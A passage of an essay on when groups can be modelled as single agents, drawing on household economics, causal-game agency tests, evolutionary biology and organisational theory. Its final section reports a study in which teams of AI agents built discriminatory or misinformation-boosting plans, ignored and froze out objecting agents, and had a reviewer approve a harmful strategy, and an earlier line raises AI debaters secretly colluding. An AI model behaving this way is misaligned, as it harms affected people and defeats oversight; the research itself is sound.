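Economists can run a more demanding test on people, using records of what they buy. Suppose the price of coffee rises by a penny and a shopper gets just enough extra money to keep her as well off as before. She will probably buy a little less coffee and a little more tea. If she is maximising a single utility function within her budget, the change in her tea purchases must equal the change in her coffee purchases when tea, instead, goes up by a penny:

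∂(tea) / ∂(price of coffee) = ∂(coffee) / ∂(price of tea)

Economists call this Slutsky symmetry. It holds because both sides measure how the cost of keeping her equally well off responds to the two prices together, and the order of the prices doesn't matter.

In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (1998), Browning and Chiappori applied the test to a series of Canadian household spending surveys. The data were compatible with symmetry for people living alone but not for couples. The couples also failed a test of income pooling. Their spending depended on which partner had earned the money, which would not matter to a single decision-maker with a given sum to spend.

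The couples were not simply erratic, however. Browning and Chiappori replaced the single decision-maker with two people who have their own preferences and reach efficient decisions, meaning that neither could be made better off without making the other worse off. One can think of such a couple as maximising a weighted sum of two utilities:

μU<sub>1</sub> + (1 − μ)U<sub>2</sub>

The weight μ represents the first partner's influence. A change in prices or incomes may shift μ, which moves the couple's purchases towards one partner's tastes. This disturbs the symmetry, but only in a limited way, because the whole shift depends on a single number. Tests on the couples rejected none of the model's restrictions.

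The same reasoning extends to larger households. A household of k members has k − 1 independent weights, and Lechene and Preston (2000) explain that the departure from symmetry can have up to k − 1 independent components. In principle, then, an economist could learn something about how many people were making a household's decisions from how those decisions were inconsistent.

Passing the test would not show that a couple is a group agent. If μ never changed, the weighted sum would be one fixed utility function, and the couple would seem to spend like one person. This could happen because they shared the same aims or because one of them had always controlled the money.

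Economists often apply the theory of a single consumer to households and even, according to an earlier abstract of *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, to "whole economies". In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that this has little justification, by proving that perfectly rational traders can together produce almost any pattern of market demand, including patterns that no single rational chooser would show. Market demand must still meet a few conditions, such as staying the same if all prices and incomes double, but consistency of choice is not one of them.

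Two shoppers, Carla and Dev, illustrate the problem. Each has £12 to spend every week. Carla always buys six bags of rice and spends the rest on lentils. Dev always buys six bags of lentils and spends the rest on rice.

| | Week 1: rice £1, lentils £2 | Week 2: rice £2, lentils £1 |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 6 rice, 3 lentils | 6 rice, 0 lentils |
| Dev | 0 rice, 6 lentils | 3 rice, 6 lentils |
| Total | 6 rice, 9 lentils | 9 rice, 6 lentils |

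Each shopper is consistent, but their combined shopping is not. In week 1 they spent £24 on 6 rice and 9 lentils, when 9 rice and 6 lentils would have cost £21. If one person had bought all this, we would infer that she preferred the basket with more lentils. But in week 2 she paid £24 for 9 rice and 6 lentils, when the basket with more lentils would have cost £21.

The theorem shows only what can happen, and actual markets may behave more regularly. But it means that consistent traders do not guarantee a consistent market. In the ant example, by contrast, inconsistent members formed a consistent colony.

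### How much consistency an agent needs

A test that disqualified a group from being an agent for any inconsistency would disqualify people too. Adding a worse option can change which of the others people choose, and they agonise over choices that hardly matter. List and Pettit acknowledge that real individuals' judgments are seldom complete, consistent and deductively closed. Some inconsistency may even be reasonable. For example, a careful author can believe every sentence in her book and also believe that, like most books, it contains a mistake somewhere.

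One reply is to treat consistency as a matter of degree. The economist Sydney Afriat proposed measuring inconsistency by the share of her budget a shopper would have to be wasting for her choices to make sense. Treated as one shopper, Carla and Dev would be wasting £3 in every £24, or 12.5 per cent. An observer could require a group to score no worse than ordinary people do. This standard would be fairer than requiring perfect consistency, but it would not establish how consistent a group must be to have agency.

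A consistency test would also pass systems that we have no reason to call agents. A colony that always moved into the nearest cavity, however damp, would be perfectly consistent, and no decoy could change its choice. A high consistency score is therefore weak evidence of agency unless the system also passes tests like those in the kitchen, where the robot had to change its methods to reach its goal.

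A low score can be misleading as well, because the same inconsistency may matter to one system and not to another. When the boat club gets its raft back but has lost £60 from its shared account, the treasurer will complain, and the members will probably stop holding votes about boats. Nobody will complain about the missing £3 in Carla and Dev's shopping, because both of them got exactly what they wanted each week. The waste appears only when an economist adds up their baskets as if they belonged to one person.

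## Whether a group can be modelled as one agent

Modelling Carla and Dev as one shopper fails because no single person would choose their combined purchases. For some groups, though, a model with one chooser predicts behaviour very well. Jørgensen and colleagues turn this difference into a formal test. A group passes to the extent that a model with one rational chooser predicts what it does, including how it would respond to an intervention such as a tax on its members.

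### Policies and what changes them

The test uses causal models, which list some variables and describe how each depends on the others. In a model of an ice-cream van, the number of customers depends on the weather and the price. A causal game is a causal model in which some variables are decisions made by people who care about the outcome. In this example, the seller sets the price and cares about her profit.

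Each of these variables has a mechanism variable, which describes the rule that produces its value. The rule for the price is the seller's policy, such as charging £2, or £3 on hot days. The rule for the number of customers is how many people will buy at each price in each kind of weather. On a hot day, the seller charges £3 under her existing policy. But if a rival van parks nearby, fewer people will buy at any price, and she may adopt a new policy. A vending machine with the same two prices would keep the same pricing rule after the van arrived.

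Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent relative to a utility function and a notion of rationality. A mechanism variable is an agent if, however one sets the other mechanisms, it takes a setting that is rational for that utility function. The notion of rationality they mainly use is best response. If U is the utility, s the policy and c the setting of all the other mechanisms, then s is a best response when:

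E[U | s, c] ≥ E[U | s′, c] for every alternative policy s′

A constant utility function would make anything an agent, so the paper also defines a non-trivial agent, whose response to the same observations must differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Unlike the vending machine, the seller can meet this condition.

This definition excludes less than the term "non-trivial agent" suggests, since even a weathervane can meet it. In a wetter climate, the vane would rust and turn more stiffly in the same wind, and a constant utility function makes a stiff vane exactly as rational as a loose one. Calling something a non-trivial agent is therefore informative only if its utility function is informative.

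### Comparing a simple model with a detailed one

A driver's model of a car might include only the pedals, the steering wheel and the speed, while a mechanic's includes the fuel pump and the cylinders. The driver's model is a causal abstraction of the mechanic's if both predict the same speed, including when somebody presses the accelerator.

To test a group, an analyst needs a detailed model of the members and a simple model in which the group is one chooser. She also needs two translations. One, τ, converts what the members do into what the group does. The other, ω, converts interventions on the members into interventions on the group. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers:

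τ(result of y in the detailed model) = result of ω(y) in the simple model

If the results are uncertain, the probabilities must match. The models must also agree when nobody intervenes. Jørgensen and colleagues call the abstraction strong if, in addition, every change to the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to something one could do to the members.

### A learner made of two parts

Some programs that learn from rewards consist of an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward from each action and adjusts its predictions to minimise their error. The actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither part maximises reward, and the critic's error would be zero even if it correctly predicted no reward for every action.

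Suppose such a program steers a delivery robot, which arrives on time 30 per cent of the time by the street and 80 per cent of the time through the park. It has a 0.9 probability of a reward if it is on time and 0.1 if it is late. The correct predictions are:

street: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

park: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The actor therefore chooses the park. If a flood cuts the chance of crossing the park on time to 10 per cent, the critic's prediction for the park drops to 0.18 and the actor switches to the street. If there is no flood but the owner starts rewarding lateness, the predictions become 0.66 for the street and 0.26 for the park, and the actor again switches to the street. A single agent that maximised reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any such probabilities, so the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the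 pair.

The proof resolves a puzzle about the robot, which as a whole plainly behaves as if it had an incentive to affect whether it is late. A standard method for finding out what a single agent has an incentive to influence suggests that neither part has this incentive when the method is applied to each separately. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had already suggested that one could model the two parts as a single agent but, according to Jørgensen and colleagues, gave no argument for doing so.

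The result assumes a critic whose predictions are always correct. A real critic would need many deliveries to learn about the flood, and until then the robot would keep getting wet. The models describe the behaviour the parts settle into, and Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not describe the learning itself. The one-agent model also has no variable for the critic, so it cannot represent tampering with it. If somebody changed the critic so that it always predicted 0.9 for the street, the robot would take the street on a dry day.

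### Two members with the same payoff

One might expect a group whose members all want the same thing to pass easily. Suppose Ana and her friend Ben each choose between an old messaging app and a new one, and both of them receive the payoff shown:

| | Ben: old app | Ben: new app |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: old app | 1 | 0 |
| Ana: new app | 0 | 2 |

Suppose two people receive the same payoff, which is highest when both use a new app. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new app. But if both are using the old one, neither can gain by switching alone, because the payoff would drop from 1 to 0. A model that treats them as two agents therefore has two stable outcomes, while the one-agent model has only one. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude from a game with these payoffs that two best-responding agents with a shared utility function may not form one best-responding agent.

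The pair passes if Ana and Ben instead use what Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality, where each chooses on the assumption that the other will then make the best response. Ana and Ben each expect 1 from the old app and 2 from the new one, so both choose the new app. To reason this way, each has to believe that the other is an agent and know what the other wants. If the two apps were equally good, Ana and Ben would also need some way to avoid picking different ones.

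A group passes the test if its members' responses to each other lead to the actions a single chooser would have taken, whether or not the members share an aim. The actor and the critic therefore pass despite their different aims, and Ana and Ben may fail even though they have the same one.

### Parts that never change their rules

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent, in any strong abstraction that meets one further condition, if the parts that make up its decision never change their rules in response to anything else. Ten street lamps that each come on when the light falls below a fixed level are such a group, because their rules would stay the same even if the residents all moved away or burglars started to prefer well-lit streets.

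The proof compares any two settings of the surroundings in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, one could arrange matching surroundings for the actual lamps. The lamps follow the same rules in both, so they respond identically to the same light. The simple model must agree with the detailed one, so the street responds identically there too. A non-trivial agent would have to respond differently to the same light at least once, so the street is not one in the simple model.

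The simple model must also distinguish between circumstances that the parts respond to differently. Suppose the model records only whether the street is dark, counting dusk as dark, and one lamp comes on at dusk while the other nine wait until night. If dusk makes up half of the dark hours, an average of 5.5 lamps will be on when it is dark. If dusk makes up a tenth of them, the average will be 9.1. The street would seem to respond differently to darkness, even though every lamp still followed the same rule.

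Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could help show that AI systems debating each other to help people judge who is right are not secretly cooperating. But this theorem would give no assurance about systems that adapt to each other, which are the most likely to collude.

### Five countries voting on pollution

To try the test on larger groups, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If q is a country's own pollution and Q is the world's, each of its citizens has the utility:

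aq − bq² − dQ²

The first two terms can represent the benefits of industry, which eventually diminish, and the third can represent the harm from pollution. The numbers a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. The researchers lowered a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated where the votes would settle.

In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². Its best choice satisfies:

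q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

The researchers first estimated the ratio D/B for each country, usually by taxing only the other countries and measuring how its pollution changed with the world total. Then they trained a neural network on 1,000 random sets of taxes to find the values of A/B that gave the best predictions, and tested it on 500 new sets. The baseline always predicted the untaxed result. The table gives the average error, summed over the five countries.

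| | Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Median voting | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error with countries as agents | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Reduction in error | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, and payments make honest reporting their best strategy. The country then chooses the level that gives its citizens the greatest total utility. Adding up utility functions of this form gives another of the same form. If three citizens' values of a are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, their country's A is 1.5, and a tax of 0.1 on one of them reduces it to 1.4. The country is therefore exactly the kind of agent the model assumes, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning.

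Under median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels its citizens want. No formula guarantees that the country will act like one agent, because a tax can change which citizen is the median. But even the smallest country had 99 citizens, and those near the median probably wanted almost the same level, so the outcome would have shifted smoothly as the taxes changed.

With a random dictator, one citizen chosen at random decides for the whole country. The taxes lowered a by at most 0.1, from starting values between 0.35 and 0.65, while b could be almost twice as large for one citizen as for another in the same country. The choice of dictator could therefore matter much more than the taxes, and the network had no information about who was chosen. It may have fitted chance differences between dictators as if they were effects of the taxes, which would explain why it did worse than a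 method that ignored the taxes.

In any single draw, however, the country behaves exactly like one rational agent, the citizen drawn as dictator. The single-agent model fails across draws because a different citizen decides each time. If the same citizen always decided, the country would pass the test, but the analyst would be measuring that citizen's agency.

### How much the analyst decides

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity before realism. They invented the citizens, chose the range of preferences by hand, and gave the countries utility functions that imitate those of the citizens. Nobody has run the test on real countries. That would require data on how countries responded to many different interventions.

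The baseline is also easy to beat. A network trained to predict pollution directly from the taxes, without treating anyone as an agent, might have done equally well. If so, modelling countries as agents would need some other advantage. Jørgensen and colleagues mention that such a model can predict how one country would react to another's policy, but the errors in the table do not measure how well it does so.

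A more serious difficulty is that the network could choose a new value of A/B for each country under every set of taxes. Rearranging the equation for a country's best choice gives:

A/B = 2q + 2(D/B)Q

Any levels of pollution that a voting rule produces are rational for some values of A/B. For example, if a country with a D/B of 0.1 pollutes 2 units when the world total is 10, an A/B of 6 makes 2 units its best choice. A country could roll dice once to set its pollution for each possible set of taxes, always keep to the results, and still fit the model exactly. The low errors therefore mainly show that pollution depended on the taxes in a way regular enough for a network to learn.

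This is the triviality problem again, except that the free choice is now in the translation rather than the utility function. One remedy would be to require that a country's A/B depend only on its own citizens' taxes. The model would then predict that foreign taxes affect the country only by changing the world's total pollution, which could easily turn out to be false. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves countries would still pass, because A is a sum over their own citizens. Jørgensen and colleagues leave such restrictions to be decided case by case.

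The analyst also chooses the notion of rationality, which determines whether Ana and Ben pass. An honest report would therefore include the variables, utility function, translation and notion of rationality along with the result. Two analysts who disagreed could still compare how well their models predicted the effects of an intervention that neither had used for fitting.

### Groups shaped by natural selection

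If every ant followed rules fixed at birth, a colony could be in the same position as the street lamps. It might get round many obstacles in an afternoon, but only by applying the same rules to new smells. Over thousands of generations, however, natural selection changes the rules. *Capturing the superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen, 2009) examines when natural selection justifies treating a group as an agent that maximises its reproductive success.

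They too compare a simple description with a detailed one. The detailed description follows changes in the frequency of genes. In the simple one, each group is an agent, its strategy is its phenotype (the traits it displays), and its objective is its expected reproductive success. For the simple description to be fully justified, six statements must hold:

1. When every group is optimal, selection is not expected to change how common any gene is.
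2. When every group is optimal, no rare new gene can spread.
3. When all groups fall equally short of the optimum, selection is again not expected to change how common any gene is.
4. When all groups fall equally short, at least one rare new gene could spread.
5. When some groups are closer to the optimum than others, the expected change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with the groups' relative success.
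6. When selection is changing nothing and no new gene could spread, every group is optimal.

Groups of genetically identical members satisfy all six statements. Groups whose members differ genetically but have equal expected reproductive success satisfy four of the six. The fourth statement fails because a better group might need several carriers of a new gene, and while the gene is rare, its carriers may be scattered among different groups. Ana and Ben were similarly stuck because neither could improve matters by switching alone. The sixth statement depends on the fourth, so it fails too.

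If members can differ both genetically and in their expected success, none of the six holds in general. Suppose one group has three helpers and one non-helper, and another has one helper and three non-helpers. In the first group, each helper has 5 offspring and the non-helper has 7. In the second, the helper has 3 and each non-helper has 5. The group with more helpers does better, by 22 offspring to 18. But helpers produce only 18 of the 40 offspring, so if offspring resemble their parents, the share of helpers falls from 50 to 45 per cent. Gardner and Grafen use an equation by George Price that divides such a change into two parts:

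change = selection between groups + selection within groups

Here the change is 0.025 − 0.075, or −0.05. A biologist who treated the groups as maximising agents would have expected helping to spread.

No real species is likely to be completely free of selection within groups. Gardner and Grafen still think modelling a group as one agent can be useful where such selection is negligible, as it is for most traits of honeybee colonies, whose workers police one another's reproduction. They argue that this policing cannot itself be an adaptation of the colony, because a colony becomes an adaptive unit only after something has suppressed the competition inside it.

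A group can satisfy all six statements and still perform badly. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) explains that apparent purpose does not imply perfection, and that even a broken watch's design shows what it was for. By contrast, the simulation would have predicted pollution incorrectly if its countries had not chosen what was best for them. Gardner and Grafen also assume, for simplicity, that phenotypes are hard-wired, so a clump of identical cells could satisfy their conditions without being able to change its behaviour, for example to find a new way round an obstacle.

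Their conditions also involve choices by the analyst. Gardner and Grafen call the choice of objective largely arbitrary, and suggest that an objective other than reproductive success might justify treating more groups as agents. Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, point out that the answer also depends on whether one considers only the genes present or all those that might have been. In a clonal group where some members have more offspring than others, selection among the members has no effect now, but it would if they differed genetically. If all possible genes count, a group whose members have equal expected reproductive success is therefore a clearer case of a single agent than a clonal group.

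Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, apply the same approach to colonies with one queen and sterile workers. They introduce new variants as whole groups instead of scattered individuals, and suggest that this change might make the two statements that failed in 2009 hold. In their model, all six statements hold whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine what the colony does. If the workers' genes play a part, the queen must be related to the workers, because otherwise selection might be unable to act on those genes. All six fail if workers can also reproduce or there are several queens, as is common in nature.

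Twyman and Gardner note that when the queen's genes determine everything, one can regard the workers as an extension of her body. The colony then passes the test, but only in the way that a country with a permanent dictator would. The colony also passes when the queen and workers both influence what it does, even though no single insect's genes determine the colony's behaviour.

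## Which goals belong to the whole and which to the parts

The goals of a group, such as an ant colony or a firm, cannot be validly inferred from the goals of its members, or the reverse, because the conclusion can be false even when the premise is true. A model that treats an ant colony as one agent, for example, may predict what the colony does without describing any ant's goals.

A room with two devices in it can illustrate both mistakes. A heater supplies heat in proportion to 23 − T, where T is the temperature in degrees, and a cooler removes heat in proportion to T − 19. The devices are equally strong, and the room has such good insulation that it loses almost no heat by itself. If k is the strength of each device, the room gains heat at the rate:

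k(23 − T) − k(T − 19) = 2k(21 − T)

This is zero at 21 degrees, so the room settles there. If someone opens the door on a cold day and then shuts it, the temperature will drop and climb back to 21.

The devices together might seem to be trying to keep the room at 21 degrees, but the heater's own target is 23. An observer who assumed that each device shared the goal of the whole would wrongly expect the heater to stop at 21. Similarly, the actor and critic that steered the delivery robot maximised reward together, although neither did so on its own.

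An observer who inferred the whole's goal from its parts would also go wrong. She would expect the room to reach 23 degrees if she had read only the heater's manual, and 19 if she had read only the cooler's. The inference can fail even when the parts agree. Ana and Ben got stuck with the old messaging app, though both would have gained from the new one.

It is doubtful that even the heater and cooler together have the goal of keeping the room at 21 degrees. The room returns to 21 after a draught, which is some evidence that they do. But if the cooler loses half its power, the room will settle at about 21.7 degrees, and the heater will do nothing to bring it back to 21.

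### Switching off the cooler

Suppose the heater's target were 25 and the cooler's 17. The room would then gain heat at the rate:

k(25 − T) − k(T − 17) = 2k(21 − T)

This is the same formula as before, so the room would settle at the same temperature and recover from a draught at the same speed. A single air conditioner, twice as strong and set to 21 degrees, would produce the same behaviour. So you can't work out the devices' targets, or even how many devices there are, from a record of the temperature.

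Changing the weather would not help much, because the formulas match whenever the temperature is between 19 and 23. A heat wave that pushed the room to 24 degrees would reveal a difference, because the heater with a target of 23 would have shut off while the one with a target of 25 would still be working against the cooler.

Switching off the cooler is much easier. The room will then warm to 23 degrees in one case and 25 in the other. If the observer knows that the devices are equally strong, she can also work out the cooler's target, since the two targets must add up to 42. Otherwise she can find it by turning the cooler back on and switching off the heater.

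Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning face a similar difficulty. They try to infer from an agent's behaviour what reward it is maximising, but many different rewards usually fit. Suppose a robot loses a point for every second it takes to reach an exit. It would choose the same route if it also gained a point for each step towards the exit and lost one for each step away, because these extra points add up to the same total on every route. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this result in 1999.

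Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an experimenter can rule out many of the candidate rewards by choosing several environments and watching the agent in each. With a group, she may also have to intervene on the members, as the heater and cooler show. In one version of Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice and some cheese, both mice benefit whichever finds it, and in the other they compete to get there first. Both mice might run straight for the cheese in either version. If the observer held one back, the other would no longer need to hurry if they were competing, but would have just as much reason to reach the cheese if they shared the benefit.

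### What an organisation is trying to do

Opposing targets are common in firms. Suppose a sales manager orders more stock whenever the warehouse holds fewer than 2,300 boxes, so that customers never have to wait. The finance manager cuts orders whenever the warehouse holds more than 1,900, because unsold boxes tie up money. The stock may stay around 2,100 for years although nobody in the firm wants that number. When the finance manager goes on leave, the stock will start to rise.

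In 1961 the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished an organisation's official goals, which appear in its charter and annual reports, from its operative goals, which it pursues through its actual policies. Kerr (1975) gives "All Americans are entitled to health care" as an example of an official goal. Hardly anyone will object to it, because it doesn't say where the money will come from or what else will have to wait. An operative goal has to settle those questions, so fewer people accept it.

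Perrow's main example was the general hospital. He expected its operative goals to depend on which group controlled the most important task at the time. Trustees may dominate while a hospital is raising money and winning local support, doctors when it depends on their specialised skills, and administrators when the main difficulty is coordinating departments. The official goal could remain caring for the sick throughout.

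An observer can't always infer operative goals from what staff do. Kerr describes reward systems that encourage behaviour the people offering the rewards are trying to discourage. If a firm pays its repair staff for each visit, for example, they may make three visits where one would do. The firm's executives may want this, or they may not have noticed. One way to find out is to show them the figures and see whether they change the pay scheme.

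In a 1964 paper on the concept of an organisational goal, Herbert Simon questioned whether an organisation's decisions usually have a single goal. Suppose a farmer buys the cheapest cattle feed that contains at least 16 per cent protein. Her goal seems to be to save money, with protein as a constraint, but she might buy exactly the same feed if she wanted the most protein she could get at that price. Simon thought it partly arbitrary to call one requirement the goal when a decision has to satisfy them all. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* describes profit in a similar way, as a minimum that a firm has to make before it gives priority to other things.

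Simon also separated the goals that guide people's decisions at work from their motives for accepting those goals. A warehouse clerk who orders more boxes is acting on the goal of keeping customers supplied, but she may care only about her wages. If so, she would carry out the opposite instruction just as well. This is one reason an organisation can steadily pursue a goal that few of its members care about.

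### Three explanations of the Cuban missile crisis

The political scientist Graham Allison made the choice between whole and parts central to his study of the Cuban missile crisis, in an article of 1969 and then in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union eventually withdrew the missiles. Allison explained these events with three models:

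- **Rational actor.** A government is a single agent that chooses the best means to its ends. The Soviet Union might have sent the missiles to protect Cuba or to catch up with American nuclear forces.
- **Organisational process.** A government is a collection of organisations that mostly follow established routines, and its leaders can disturb these only to a limited extent.
- **Governmental politics.** A government's action is the result of bargaining among officials with different aims and different amounts of influence.

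The first model does not readily explain why the missile sites were so easy to recognise from the air. The Soviet government took great care to ship the missiles secretly, yet the crews built the sites in a standard layout with little camouflage. According to the second model, the crews built them as they did at home, where they didn't need to hide them. The first of the two mistakes would be to infer from the government's wish for secrecy that the crews were also trying to be secret.

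The American response illustrates the second. Several of Kennedy's advisers, including his military chiefs, wanted to bomb the sites, but that did not mean the United States wanted to. The third model explains the blockade by the arguments and alliances among the advisers. Such bargaining can produce a result that no participant would have chosen alone, as with the 21 degrees.

Allison regarded the models as complementary, but they make different predictions. If bargaining determined the response, replacing a few advisers might have changed it, whereas on the first model any competent advisers should have reached much the same decision. Nobody can rerun the crisis to test these predictions. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that a president chooses his advisers and decides which of them to listen to, so an apparent bargain among officials may largely reflect the president's own values. In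 that case the observer would again have found one person's goal, as with the country ruled by a permanent dictator.

Ordinary changes in membership provide a rough test of whether a goal belongs to a group or to its members. Gehring and Marx (2023), in *Group Actors*, point out that a group's decision may stay the same when a new member joins or a state sends a different representative. They give the example of the committees that manage United Nations sanctions, which seem to follow informal rules based on precedent even though their members often disagree. If such a committee kept deciding the same way after all its members had changed, the pattern would be hard to attribute to any of the original members. But newcomers may also adopt a committee's outlook, as Gehring and Marx report of committees in the European Union, and the members would then share the group's goal because they had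 acquired it from the group.

### Whether a system's purpose is what it does

Some writers on organisations would infer a system's purpose only from its results, rather than from anyone's intentions. The British management consultant Stafford Beer held that "the purpose of a system is what it does", and that there is no point in claiming that its purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. Beer (2002) repeated the dictum in *What is cybernetics?*, an address at the University of Valladolid. In his view, a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions" (quoted in Quality Digest).

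Beer knew that this made purposes depend on the observer. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he complained about a small, noisy train he had to take from his home in Wales, and concluded that its purpose was to stop him working or smoking on the journey. He admitted that such examples might be absurd.

Others have made the dictum into a claim about design. The blog post *Systems* (2024) recommends starting from the assumption that a system was designed to produce exactly the results it does. An observer of the heater and cooler who started there would suppose that somebody had wanted 21 degrees.

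In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against the dictum that "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). If a cancer hospital cures two-thirds of its patients, he argued, its purpose is still to cure as many as it can. *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* supports this by considering how the hospital would respond to two proposals. It would probably adopt a cheap and easy way to cure more patients. But if its cure rate were about to rise to 70 per cent, it would fire anyone who suggested getting a doctor to start drinking again to bring the rate back down to two-thirds.

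Each proposal is a small intervention, like opening the door of the heated room. A hospital whose goal was to cure two-thirds of its patients would resist a rise in the cure rate as well as a fall. Alexander also argues that knowing a system's goal can help predict its behaviour even when the system constantly fails to reach it. Iran's intelligence service has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme, but an observer who knows it is trying to keep them out will expect it to question security staff and intercept messages.

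Another of Alexander's examples closely resembles the heater and cooler. Some groups in San Francisco build shelters for homeless people, while others defend homeless people's right not to be forced into them. He thinks this conflict prolongs homelessness, although neither side is trying to. In his view, treating the two sides as one system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness makes the situation harder to understand. It would also suggest the wrong remedy, because an observer would look for someone who wanted homelessness to continue.

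In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, Aashish Reddy defended a weaker version of the dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does. He grants that the dictum works badly for hospitals and armies, whose results depend on how hard their problems are, but thinks it works better when the results come from an organisation's own structure. If a civil service says it exists to deliver rapid change but rewards caution and slowness when it could reward something else, Reddy considers its conduct a better guide to its purpose than its announcements.

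Applying this distinction requires knowing what the organisation could have done. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method, proposed by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that measures what an AI system can do and then checks how much of that capability it uses for a given goal. For a civil service, the equivalent would be to check how quickly it acts in an emergency. If it can approve a payment in three days during a flood but normally takes three months, the difficulty of approving payments does not explain the delay. Its staff might still be prioritising fraud prevention, so the comparison would not show that anyone wanted the delay for its own sake.

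Reddy also distinguishes a system's purpose from a goal. He argues that goals belong to individuals and depend on their mental states, whereas a purpose is the part a system plays in its surroundings. If an institution's founders, managers and staff all want different things, he asks, is its purpose "some muddled average" that none of them holds? This is a good objection to averaging people's goals, but it doesn't show that only individuals have goals, an assumption List and Pettit would reject.

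Leah Libresco Sargeant, a commenter quoted by Alexander, proposed asking whether a system would happily switch to a way of achieving its good effects without the bad ones. Alexander found the test interesting but noted that it may have no single answer. For example, if a charity were offered a way to help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive, the board, donors and junior staff might accept while the chief executive refused. This disagreement suggests that the charity's conduct is a compromise, and that an observer should predict it from the aims and influence of the people involved until some procedure settles the matter for the charity as a whole.

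Much of the dispute depends on what counts as something a system does. If only the results so far count, the dictum lets an observer infer a wish for 21 degrees from a temperature of 21 degrees. If how the system would respond to a broken cooler or a proposal to cure more patients also counts, Beer's advice to study conduct is sound, but the observer has to do much more than look at the results.

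### Groups of AI agents compared with single agents

Developers of AI systems make the second inference when they assume that a team of well-behaved agents will behave well. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) warns that good behaviour by a system's components does not always produce good behaviour by the whole, and that the same is true of bad behaviour. It recommends assessing effects at the level of the whole system.

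Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested the assumption by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same language model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy advised a client. Its managers, specialists and interns were copies of the model that had different instructions and communicated by email. The single agents received a list of the same roles and had to imagine the discussion among them.

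The researchers based these ten tasks on cases in which American regulators had punished companies. In one task, the client was a regional bank that wanted to increase its profits. This was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that had increased its profits through discriminatory lending. Other language models graded each proposal for its business value and for how well it followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Shen and colleagues call the second grade an ethics score, but they do not claim to have settled what is ethical.

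On average, the teams scored higher than the single agents on business value and lower on ethics. Single agents refused the work more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. This explained only part of the ethics gap, which shrank from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale when the researchers excluded refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, with an average score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents.

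The other two tasks involved writing software. In one, a program had to choose news articles that would attract as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more. In the other, it had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home. The teams' programs recommended more false stories and missed more cases of sepsis.

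Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why. Managers had divided the work into narrow pieces, and agents asked only to do a web search or a financial projection did not consider whether the plan was harmful. In Simon's terms, each agent received some of the requirements that the final decision should have met, and the ethical ones were often dropped. When some agents in the consultancy objected, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them, so the agent writing the proposal was less likely to refuse.

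Reviewers did not help much either. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

The gap varied by model. Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how far single agents outscored teams on a 0-to-1 ethics scale.

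| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, the newer model improved the single agents and the teams by the same amount, so the gap between them stayed the same. Two OpenAI models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. The study therefore establishes that a group of agents can do what its members would avoid if each had the whole task, but not that groups usually will.

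The study by Shen and colleagues gives less support to the idea that the teams had acquired goals of their own. The teams were given the aim of raising profits or views as part of the task, and they pursued it while dropping a constraint that single agents kept. The study also varied how many members of the consultancy were told to ignore ethics. Teams with more members without those instructions scored higher on ethics and lower on business value, so a team's behavior still depended on what its members were like.

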